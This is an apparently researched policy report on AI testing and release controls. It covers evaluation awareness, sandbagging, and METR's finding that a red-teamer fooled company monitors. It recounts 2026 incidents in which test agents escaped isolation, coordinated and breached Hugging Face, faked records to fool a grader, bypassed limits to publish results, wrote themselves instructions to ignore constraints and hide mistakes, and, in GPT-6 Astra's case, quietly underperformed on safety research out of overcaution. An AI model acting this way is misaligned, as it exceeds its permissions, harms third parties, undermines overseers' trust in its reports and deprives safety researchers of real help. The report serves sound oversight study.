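A small experiment by peralice suggests that the effect can be large. It used Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 with stricter safeguards, in a scenario where the model often cheated. Telling the model in one line that the scenario was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior reduced its cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it is direct evidence that a model related to the one in Anthropic's audit can cheat much less when told what a test is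 for.

#### When awareness makes a model look worse

OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) found the opposite effect in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, which compared how six models responded to warnings in a safety test and in similar situations during real coding work. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned an evaluation in 57% to 84% of test runs but only 5% to 24% of the real cases, Infobae reports.

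The models' success seems to have depended more on what they thought the test was measuring than on whether they noticed they were being tested. They succeeded 61% of the time when their reasoning correctly identified the purpose as heeding warnings, but only 23% of the time when they guessed that it was to resist malicious instructions planted in the material, presumably because they treated a genuine warning as an attack. When Hsu and Arnesen told the models only that they were in an evaluation, it made no significant difference. Naming the right purpose substantially raised the success rate, and naming the wrong one substantially lowered it.

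This may also explain the result for Fable 5.2, since the added line identified the test as a benchmark and also gave its purpose. However, the tests were only approximately matched to real cases, and six models from one company is a small sample.

OpenAI expects the problem to grow. Its *How we measure alignment* (December 3, 2026) warns that evaluation awareness could make tests overstate or understate misbehavior. More capable models more easily notice signs that a situation is artificial, so a test that seemed realistic to one generation may not seem realistic to the next. GPT-6.2 Astra already showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra, according to the OpenAI system card quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

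### What the figures imply about real behavior

The 96% figure doesn't mean that Mythos 5.2 was pretending to behave well, or that it would misbehave in 96% of real cases. A model could consider every time that it might be in a test and still act as it would in real work. Claude's constitution calls for this consistency. The figure also doesn't show that the model can tell tests from real work, because it might be just as suspicious of real work.

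To estimate a model's real behavior from tests, testers need to know how often it suspects a test, both in testing and in use, and how much suspicion changes what it does. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 1% of runs when it suspects a test and 5% when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs and 20% of real tasks, it will misbehave in about 1.2% of test runs and 4.2% of real tasks. If suspicion makes no difference, the two rates will be the same. If suspicion makes the model behave worse, as it may have done in OpenAI's study, the rate in tests will be higher than the real one.

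High awareness of being tested also reduces how much testers learn from each run. If a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of 1,000 runs, only the other 40 might show how it behaves when it suspects nothing. If the model doesn't misbehave in any of those 40, testers can rule out only misbehavior rates above about 7%. A few of the 40 may not count, since a model can recognize a test without mentioning it.

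This leaves testers unsure how to interpret improved results. Apollo Research found that special training reduced o3's rate of covert rule-breaking from 13% to 0.4%, but thought the model's awareness of being tested might explain part of the drop. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5 in tests that followed a serious incident. AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the tests was responsible, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

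Failures are easier to interpret than passes. A model's suspicion that it is being tested is a reason to discount good behavior, but AISI's investigation of the incident found that it is a poor reason to dismiss bad behavior. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for concluding that its targets were simulated. The model also frequently attacked in situations where, if researchers asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behavior in a test as important evidence of misalignment even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation.

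Not everyone accepts this. The experts AISI interviewed disagreed about whether evidence from staged opportunities to misbehave is meaningful at all.

### Capabilities that tests miss

A model's failure on a capability test is weaker evidence than a success, because the testers may not have given the model a fair chance. When AISI estimated in May 2026 how fast cyber capabilities were growing, it limited models to 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text a model processes) per task. It had used up to 100 million in other experiments, and warned that recent models would probably do better with a larger budget (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). The same update reported that a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview, tested a month after the original, solved one range in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with the original's 3 of 10. The newer checkpoint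 also solved a range that no model had solved before.

The computers that testers use can also change a score. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) found that giving an agent more or less computing resources could change its coding score by more than the few percentage points that often separate the leading models. A model that scores close to a release threshold could therefore fall on either side of it depending on the testers' equipment.

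Cheating can make a model look more capable than it is, and asking the model afterwards doesn't reliably expose the cheating. *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the five models that cheated in AISI's cyber tests admitted wrongdoing less than half the time. AISI treats its counts of cheating as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts.

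A model might also do worse on purpose (*sandbagging*). In one scenario, OpenAI let o3 learn that a high score would prevent its deployment. The released version of o3 took misaligned actions in 10.8% of samples, apparently partly because of that consequence. Release controls could give models the same reason to sandbag, since they are meant to prevent deployment when a model scores high on a dangerous capability. A 10.8% rate wouldn't invalidate a test with many questions, but a model that sandbagged consistently could make the test useless.

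The EU's Code of Practice tries to allow for these problems by requiring developers to test in ways that minimize the risk of sandbagging and to include safety margins when deciding whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026).

### Short tests of the wrong version

Outside testers may have too little time to use the methods they already have. Under the American framework, government access before release lasts at most 30 days. Fable 5.2 once worked on a single project for eight days, and testers could run only three tests of that length one after another in 30 days. With enough money and chips, they can run many copies in parallel, but people still have to read the results. Quick tests may find little. Anthropic's 24-hour check of Mythos Preview before internal use, for example, missed the model's most worrying behavior.

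METR tested an early version of Mythos 5.2 but doesn't seem to have run many tests. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi Mowshowitz thinks METR's conclusions verge on relying on anecdotes. The early version was also better at AI research than the one Anthropic released, so testing it was a cautious way to assess that capability. It's less clear how well the results apply to the released model's propensities, which later training may have changed.

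Some testers get no access to a model before its release, as happened to AISI with Claude Mythos 5.1 in September. Later that month, the White House reportedly asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models with AISI until American authorities had tested them, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*. AISI also had to pause its highest-risk cyber tests after agents used internet access to act against real people. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says AISI could resume most testing around October 1, with tighter controls on internet access and real-time monitoring. Those precautions were necessary, but they also make the tested agents less like the ones customers use.

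Even a long test of the right model may miss dangers in the product, because testers can try only some of the combinations of tools and permissions that customers will give the model.

### Ways to get better evidence

Interpretability research could help testers deal with evaluation awareness, because it gives them evidence beyond what a model does and writes. Anthropic's 43% figure depends on it. Apollo Research argues for giving outside testers access to models' internals too. But finding signs of test awareness doesn't show what the model would have done without it. To learn that, researchers would have to suppress those signs, see whether the behavior changes, and be confident that they had suppressed the right thing. So interpretability is a useful check on other tests, but it can't yet replace them.

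Another approach is to make tests so realistic that models can't recognize them as tests. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes removing an older model's answers from real conversations and having a new model write replacements. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these simulations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and nearly 100% of traditional tests. The method's estimates of how often 20 kinds of bad behavior would occur after release were off by a median factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were around tenfold.

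This is probably the best available answer to evaluation awareness in ordinary use. It is much less useful for rare behavior, and OpenAI says it can't measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. It also relies on conversations with older models, which may not include the opportunities that a more capable agent with new tools would have. For agents, OpenAI uses another model to imitate the tools, so nothing touches a live system. In a June test, the imitations were almost impossible to distinguish from real tools when that model had enough information about the original session. But by December, the company was warning that newer models could notice inconsistencies even in simulations built from real conversations.

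Monitoring real use avoids the need for simulation. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2% of them, and severe cases of agents misrepresenting their success about as often. These figures don't depend on guessing how test behavior carries over to real work, but they do depend on the researchers recognizing misbehavior. Larger samples could find rarer problems, which is one argument for periodic assessment instead of a single check before release. Evidence for a release decision has to come from internal use or a small preview, when the model is already acting on real systems.

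Outsiders may soon know more about how well a developer's tests predict its models' behavior. In November 2026, the nonprofit research lab Transluce agreed to spend six weeks inside OpenAI reviewing its alignment tests, according to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

Developers can also rely on evidence that a model isn't capable of doing much harm, whatever its propensities. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) begins its safety argument by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. METR likewise attributed the low risk mainly to limited capabilities. This is a sensible basis for a release decision, because testers who can show that a model couldn't do much harm don't have to predict what it will try to do. The evidence is sound only if testers have tried hard to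 get the model's best performance and have left a margin for abilities they missed.

The margin has to be large, because capabilities can improve faster than testers expect, as they did on AISI's hardest cyber range. Anthropic lists sudden changes in capability as a limitation of its argument.

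## The 2026 Hugging Face breach and other incidents

Testing a model can itself cause harm. In July 2026, agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI left their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Most of them ran on a model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the company uses the test to prepare its releases.

### Warnings before the breach

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent gets a piece of software with a known flaw and must use that flaw to retrieve a hidden string of characters, called a flag. OpenAI gave the agents no direct internet access and meant each to work alone. As developers often do in such tests, it also switched off the safeguards that normally block cyberattacks.

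Signs that the isolation was weak had appeared two months earlier. On May 12, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an agent in a training run left a note on an internal server asking other agents for a missing file. More agents found such notes and added their own, turning the server into an improvised message board. By May 26, agents had also reached the internet without permission, and around that time an internal team noticed both problems.

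On June 27 a monitoring tool flagged activity inside the research network. The staff on call traced it to agents taking ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the server as a message board. The staff advised that there was no need to stop the test, and it continued.

A week later, the agents used the server so heavily that it failed. Investigators found that someone or something had gained administrator-level control of it, and OpenAI took it offline. The company rebuilt the server, which happened to erase the message board, and restarted its cybersecurity tests on July 7. The leaders in charge of this response didn't know about the message board or see why it mattered, although two groups of colleagues had already come across it.

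### The breach

On July 8, agents got back onto the internet and set up a new message board. Between July 11 and July 13, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran their own commands on 41 production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from access to a single server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI did not stop the attack. Many of the agents' runs, including those of all the main coordinators, ended at about the same time early on July 12. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) could not establish why. Hugging Face shut out the remaining agents on July 13 and disclosed the intrusion on July 16. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

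Meanwhile, agents had begun targeting OpenAI's own network. On July 19 they gained administrator access to a research cluster, and an alert from a monitoring tool finally led OpenAI to stop the tests. Some of these agents ran on a second unreleased model from the same family as Astra. On July 20 OpenAI found evidence linking its agents to the Hugging Face intrusion, and it announced this on July 21.

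Even then, OpenAI needed time to find everything that was running. By July 23 staff had reported that all work involving the main model's family had stopped, but on July 29 they found and shut down another checkpoint. In the sense used here, OpenAI had lost control of its agents for at least 11 days, from July 8 to July 19, and regained it without a struggle once it looked.

### What the agents were after

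Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behavior. They had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning, along with the contents of the message board, where roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents ran on the unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

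In its first account, on July 21, OpenAI (2026) described agents so focused on passing the test that they broke into Hugging Face to steal the solutions. The investigators found a different motive. Many ExploitGym tasks are probably impossible because the flaw can't be exploited as intended. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

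Within hours of finding each other, the agents worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without solving it. But under their instructions, they would fail if they used any method other than the intended one. They concluded from the published description of the test that an automated grader would read their transcripts to check. They therefore put most of their effort into finding a way to fool the grader, and searched Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the grader worked.

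OpenAI's version of the test had no such check. The agents could have submitted their flags on the first day and received full marks.

OpenAI's first explanation had some basis. The investigators had an AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the grader and 89 in solutions or earlier attempts. The grader was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or earlier attempts for about 30.

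The agents often recognized that they were exceeding their task. One wrote in its reasoning that the attack was outside the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few refused to take part. Another, which was probably involved in the wider attack itself, vetoed a proposal to email a researcher for access to some data, saying it would be manipulation. The investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did so.

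Some agents gave up their own chance of passing so that others could learn from the result. Agents recruited volunteers for risky experiments, usually agents with little time left, and pressed reluctant volunteers to keep their promises. At least 96 transcripts also contained false records of what an agent had done. These were small trials, apparently aimed at the automated grader and not at people. Still, a developer that supervises its agents through such records has reason to worry that agents can falsify them.

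#### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose the period under investigation, supplied the data and could remove confidential information from the published report. The investigators said that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. They also acknowledged that they made some editorial decisions partly to avoid discouraging other companies from inviting outside investigators.

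A more serious limitation is that the investigators had to leave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, because many transcripts were millions of tokens long. They caught it making mistakes and, in one case, describing a deceptive act too charitably. They saw no lies but weren't confident they would have noticed any. The counts of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of motives, which depends on classifications the investigators had no time to check in detail.

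They also didn't study how training had produced this behavior, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, or how well OpenAI's safeguards worked. They couldn't run the main model because OpenAI had blocked access to it.

### What a release control would have changed

OpenAI describes the main model as a research prototype that only a few of its staff used. A law permanently banning the model's release would have made no difference to the breach. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared the case to an airplane falling on bystanders during a test flight, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why*.

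GPT-5.6 Sol is the harder case because the government reportedly cleared it for a broad launch on July 8, the day the agents got back onto the internet. But the agents in the breach ran on a test version without the safeguards customers get. Delaying the customer release by another month would not have removed the model from OpenAI's own test.

Stricter release controls might even lead to more incidents of this kind. OpenAI runs ExploitGym to find out what a model can do and which safeguards it needs before release. A regulator that demands more evidence about dangerous capabilities is asking developers to run more tests like this one, with powerful models and few restrictions. Testing is still worthwhile, because a developer that doesn't test its models will find out what they can do only when something goes wrong. But the risk is a reason for any rule that requires such a test to also require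 secure conditions for it.

A release review could have helped indirectly if it had covered the developer's conduct as well as its product. On June 27, when OpenAI's staff let the test continue, the government was deciding which customers could use GPT-5.6. If officials had instead requested every alarm raised during OpenAI's recent tests, somebody might have asked why agents that were supposed to work alone had a message board. The reporting requirement would be the useful part of such a review, and it could apply equally to a company that has no model to release.

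#### Would the usual safeguards have worked?

OpenAI replies that its products have protections that the test lacked. It ran some of the incident's transcripts through the software that reviews risky actions in its coding product, and found that the software would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. In a new test, the instructions and software normally used with its products could reduce agents' tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. The METR investigators also thought OpenAI's cyber filters would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions, though they didn't examine the question.

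This is good evidence that ordinary customers faced much less danger. But OpenAI ran these experiments afterwards, when it knew what to look for, and it calls some of them preliminary. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring when many agents are running. If it applied evenly to the 700 attackers, about seven would have remained, and in July a single agent's discovery led hundreds of others to join, though seven agents might never have found each other.

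The reply is a weaker defense of how OpenAI ran the test. The company had a reason to switch off filters that block attacks, because they would have spoiled a test of attacking ability. It had no such reason to leave the agents' reasoning unmonitored, since monitoring needn't interfere with a test. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) estimates that the company's current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That would have been enough time to prevent it if the team had acted. In June, however, staff had received an alarm, correctly identified its source and let the agents continue.

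If OpenAI is right about its safeguards, a review of the version that customers get would have revealed little about the danger, because stronger safeguards make the released version behave less like the company's internal version.

### A security lapse or a misaligned system?

One can read the incident as a failure of ordinary security. Many test machines shared the same login for the internal server, staff had seen warning signs since May, and OpenAI restarted the tests within days of discovering that the server had been compromised. Many of its later fixes, such as stricter limits on network access, are what any company would do after a break-in by human hackers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate and points out that the company didn't know about the breach for a week.

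The security expert Marcus Hutchins told Straight Arrow, in *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*, that OpenAI's disclosure was a PR announcement first and an admission of fault second. OpenAI may well have been happy to advertise its models' abilities, but the breach itself was real, since Hugging Face had disclosed it five days before OpenAI did and outside investigators later read the agents' transcripts.

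The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI accepts that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity practices, and calls this the immediate lesson. It worries more that today's training can produce agents with "goals of their own" that deliberately break safety rules and hide what they have done. Better security can reduce agents' opportunities to do this, but it doesn't change their tendency to take those opportunities. The panel also doubts that safeguards designed today will still work once agents can understand and plan around them. It therefore warns that stopping this incident doesn't guarantee that people will keep control of more capable agents.

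OpenAI's own findings support much of this. In a training run that contributed to the main model, agents increasingly probed systems that were off limits, and some earned rewards for it, so training strengthened the behavior. The agents also found previously unknown flaws in the software, so good security practice would have made the breach harder but perhaps not impossible.

"Goals of their own" needs some qualification. The agents began by trying to pass a test that OpenAI had set them, which is reward hacking on a very large scale. They then took on goals from one another, and some stopped working on their assigned tasks to help the group. This was a real departure from what OpenAI wanted, but it isn't evidence that the model had a lasting aim it would have pursued whatever its task.

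Cotra and her fellow investigators put more emphasis on cooperation. They found that the group reached milestones that even a very long-running agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached alone, partly because some agents sacrificed their own results. New arrivals joined quickly, and of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90% took part. A developer that tests one agent at a time could easily miss the dangerous behavior, because much of it began only after an agent had encountered others.

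The security reading identifies what OpenAI could have fixed most quickly. It explains how the agents got out but not why they tried, and why they tried will matter more as agents get better at finding flaws. On either reading, the failure was unrelated to giving customers access to a model.

### An unreleased model publishes its results

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) disclosed a smaller escape the day before the company admitted its part in the breach. It involved an unreleased model designed to work alone for very long periods, which had become famous in May for disproving Erdős's long-standing unit distance conjecture in geometry.

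In an internal test, the model found a faster way to train a small language model. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, the company's internal chat service, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to post them on GitHub, a website for sharing code. The model followed the benchmark's instructions, spending an hour finding a way around the restrictions that blocked outside access before publishing its results. Earlier models had given up at the same obstacle.

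OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other participants had already seen the method, and several later record-breaking entries used it. The harm was trivial but irreversible, and closing the post would also have been too late to contain dangerous results.

After this and other incidents, OpenAI suspended internal access to the model. It wrote new tests based on the failures, trained the model to remember its instructions during long tasks, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. It then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards in the following weeks. This was in effect a staged release within the company, and it seems to have worked. A control on public release would have changed nothing, because only OpenAI's staff had the model. Outsiders didn't learn about the escape for at least ten weeks, according to Transformer. State law may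 not have required OpenAI to report even the Hugging Face breach.

### The other published cases

*OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving by October 16, 2026, most of them from May or June. OpenAI disclosed four of the cases in October, and these involved financial, medical and government data. It rated two of the four critical but had taken months to discover or disclose them.

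The most politically damaging case was in Australia, where an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, the public health insurance system, in June. The government didn't hear about it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

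OpenAI published six less dramatic cases in September. IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026) describes an unreleased model that, in the summaries it used to continue long tasks, wrote itself instructions to disregard its normal constraints. OpenAI found 27 such summaries. In one, according to Martin's *OpenAI discloses six new AI misalignment incidents of 'rogue' behaviour* (2026), the model described itself as free from the roles that bind other chatbots. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol similarly left itself instructions to hide mistakes from users and to invent missing data.

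Another unreleased model was asked a question about lakes that required citing a web page. It answered correctly, but uploaded its own file to the internet so that it would have a page to cite. A model looking for earnings figures for a California county used somebody's exposed access key without permission, failed to find the figures and made them up. In the last two cases, agents communicated or shared files through channels nobody had approved, using an internal code repository in one case and public websites in the other.

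OpenAI found all six incidents during training or evaluation, according to CBS News' *OpenAI reveals 6 more incidents of "unexpected or concerning" AI behavior*. The table sorts these and the others by the model's status at the time.

| Model's status | Incidents | What a release control could have changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unreleased | Most of the Hugging Face breach; at least part of the attack on OpenAI's network; the GitHub post; instructions to disregard constraints; the uploaded file about lakes | Nothing about the incident. If OpenAI had planned to release the model, a review might have kept the fault from customers |
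| In training, released later | GPT-5.6 Sol's instructions to hide mistakes | A review could have checked whether the fault remained before customers got the model |
| Released during the breach, but running without customer safeguards | GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the Hugging Face breach | Nothing, because the test didn't depend on the release |
| In training or evaluation, model not named | The exposed key and invented figures; the two unapproved communication channels | Nothing about the incident, but a review might have caught the fault |
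| Unclear | The Medicare portal | Possibly something, if the agent was running on a released model |

None of the incidents whose circumstances are clear happened because a customer had access to a model. This doesn't show that released models rarely misbehave, because OpenAI can search its own training runs and tests much more thoroughly than its customers' work and chooses which cases to publish. According to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*, OpenAI warned that its September reports were neither a complete list nor evidence of how often misalignment occurs.

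Release controls look most useful in the case of GPT-5.6 Sol's hidden instructions. A model that conceals its mistakes during training may also conceal them from millions of customers, and a reviewer who knew about the problem could insist on evidence that the developer had fixed it. But the reviewer would first have to learn of the problem, and OpenAI didn't publish this case until September, more than two months after GPT-5.6's general release. Reuters reported that the company also knew its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki in the spring and decided not to disclose it. OpenAI later said that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported.

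## Risks that arise before release

In January 2025, eighteen months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* argued that checking a model at release is too late. It compares AI companies' pre-launch tests with crash tests for cars and clinical trials for medical devices. Such tests make sense when the customer is the person most at risk, because a car can't injure its driver before it leaves the factory. But a powerful AI model can harm people who have never used it, and its developer may have it for months before any customer does.

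### Theft, insiders and misaligned agents

METR points out that the risk of theft makes training harder to undo than release or internal use. A developer can stop customers from misusing a model by withdrawing it, and can stop its own staff from causing accidents with it by shutting it down. But a thief can steal the weights even if nobody is running the model, so the risk of theft lasts as long as the developer keeps them.

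Employees can also misuse a model before it is released. Kwon and Casper note that staff with the right permissions can edit an internal model's standing instructions, so one person could redirect a well-behaved agent toward harmful ends, either deliberately or by writing a bad prompt. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix and colleagues imagine an employee who secretly alters training data so that the next model, and the models it helps to build, remain loyal to that employee. This would begin as misuse because the employee would still control the models, even though the company would not.

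Misaligned agents could cause harm before release without human help. METR warned that agents inside a company might sabotage research, copy their own weights to outside machines, or persuade or coerce people into supporting them, and that some of this could happen during training. A test just before release would come too late to prevent any harm done by then.

METR considers tests before release probably necessary because they can, for example, stop customers from using a model for cybercrime. But it doesn't consider them sufficient. METR's argument was mostly a forecast when it appeared. The incidents OpenAI has since reported support the part about misaligned agents much more directly than the parts about thieves and disloyal employees.

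### Why an internal model can be more dangerous

A developer's most capable model is usually one that outsiders don't have yet. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix and colleagues. A developer also knows least about its newest model. Stix and colleagues expect companies to discover many of an internal model's abilities and faults by using it, often after something has gone wrong. Anthropic's experience with Mythos Preview fits this expectation, since the model's most worrying behavior appeared only after staff had started working with it.

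Internal models may have fewer safeguards, partly because safeguards tend to make a model less useful. Companies also have less to lose when an internal research assistant misbehaves, since it may only annoy a few engineers rather than damage the company's reputation as a misbehaving product would. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that this was speculation, because companies published almost nothing about internal use. OpenAI has since narrowed the gap between internal and customer safeguards. In August 2026 it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran GPT-6.2 Astra with tools, not only in training and tests. Zvi Mowshowitz reports that the controls on internal use of Astra resemble those on customers' use.

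A model used internally by its developer has more access than a released model, even if it is monitored more closely. An agent that helps with AI research needs chips, code and experimental results. Without deliberate limits, it might also be able to read or change its own weights, its successor's training or the software that monitors it. Kwon and Casper add that a company can train an internal model on the company's code, which makes the model better at navigating the company's systems. Staff can also turn one tested model into several variants for different jobs, and each variant then changes separately.

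A model has far fewer users inside a company than after a launch, and the company knows who they are, so the risk of misuse is probably lower during internal use. For loss of control, the number of users matters less than the number of agents and what they can access. A few thousand employees can run a great many agents, some of which work on the systems that are supposed to keep AI under control.

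### METR's assessment of four companies

The best outside evidence about these agents comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, which covers February 16 to March 16, 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited written reasoning. They also shared confidential information about the models' capabilities, how staff used and monitored AI, and how fast the technology was improving. METR assessed whole companies rather than single models and didn't tie the work to a launch, so the findings could cover a model that its developer didn't intend to sell.

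METR asked whether agents inside these companies could start a rogue deployment, and organized its evidence under means, motive and opportunity.

*Means* are the harmful actions that agents are capable of. To assess these, METR used several benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, including one to hack METR's own infrastructure. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, as long as progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and predicting what an opponent would do, the skills an agent would need to stay hidden.

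*Motive* is whether agents would attempt something harmful. METR gave little weight to artificial tests of motive and relied more on real incidents, some of which companies had reported to it privately. When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the work or appear to have finished it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent had done something egregious to gain long-term power.

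*Opportunity* depends on whether safeguards would stop an attempt. The most advanced models still needed to reason in ordinary language to solve hard problems, so people and monitoring software could read much of what they were planning. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behavior, but their quality varied. A METR researcher who worked inside Anthropic for several weeks, playing a hostile model, disabled or fooled its monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, and would have been caught almost immediately if the monitors could have read them as they can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that current models would find it very hard to defeat the monitors in this way.

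METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment. It also concluded that they couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept it going if the company had made shutting it down a priority. The July breach is consistent with both conclusions, since OpenAI's agents acted without permission for days but didn't keep running once the company looked for them.

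#### How far to trust it

Any company could have left the project without announcement before it approved the use of its confidential information, so readers can't know whether a fifth company took part and withdrew. Companies could also remove or anonymize confidential details, and METR mentioned this only where it thought the omission mattered a great deal to its conclusions. METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant, and it tried not to invite comparisons between companies.

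These limits make the report a poor basis for judging which company is most careful. They weaken the main finding less, because the companies had no right to approve the published report, and an assessor too eager to please them would be unlikely to have concluded that rogue deployments were plausible. The report's age is a bigger problem, because the reassuring half of its finding describes models that have since had several more capable successors. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months, and tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026.

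### Models that help to build their successors

Agents already do much of the work of building new models. Anthropic disclosed in June 2026 that Claude had written over 80% of the company's internal code, according to Transformer. OpenAI said the share of its computing power used to write internal code with AI had grown a hundredfold over six months. People may still have decided what the code should do, so these figures don't show that models directed the research. But AI's role in building new models is clearly growing. Dario Amodei has described Claude as playing a "very active role in designing the next Claude". In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released that met its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, the level below "Critical".

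Kwon and Casper conclude that the models customers get next year depend on what today's models do inside the company. An AI research assistant could subtly sabotage its successor by burying an inconvenient result or steering people toward a fruitless line of work. Because most experiments fail, its colleagues might see only another failed experiment.

#### Astra's work on safety research

On August 20, 2026, two weeks before releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI first noticed a pattern in complaints from its own researchers. On safety projects, Astra added unnecessary preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused itself. One researcher, who was using Astra to study sabotage by AI models, made no progress for days and then advanced quickly after switching to another model, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*.

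To measure the effect, OpenAI wrote pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research to make models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the items on a hidden list of requirements under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. If those items are a fair measure of useful work, a safety team would get about five-eighths as much help from Astra as a capabilities team. GPT-5.6 Sol had shown essentially no gap.

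OpenAI then removed different groups of runs to see what lay behind the difference:

| Runs that OpenAI left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Open refusals | 5 |
| Also those whose reasoning stated an intention to withhold help secretly | 4.7 |
| Also those whose reasoning expressed even a brief ethical doubt | 0.75 |

The gap almost disappears only in the last row, so it was closely associated with ethical doubts, most of which never led to a refusal or a written decision to do less. An instruction to be careful made the gap 50% larger. OpenAI therefore thinks excessive caution is the simplest explanation. Safety researchers often ask for things that look bad out of context, such as training a model to evade a monitor, and Astra may have treated those requests as suspicious. Openly refusing some of them would have been acceptable, but the problem is that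 Astra appeared to be helping.

The gap grew from almost nothing to six points during reinforcement learning. One of the graders in that training scored secret underperformance somewhat higher than open refusal or full help, but OpenAI couldn't establish that this caused the increase. It found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research or hiding its abilities in order to influence a release decision, though it couldn't rule out motives that the model never wrote down.

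Opinions differ on how alarming this is. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, Zvi Mowshowitz calls selective, silent sabotage of safety research perhaps the most fundamentally misaligned thing a model could do. He quotes Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks a surprise like this means developers don't understand their models and should back off from letting AI improve itself. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, prefers the explanation that Astra found the tasks "sketchy" but didn't want to refuse them.

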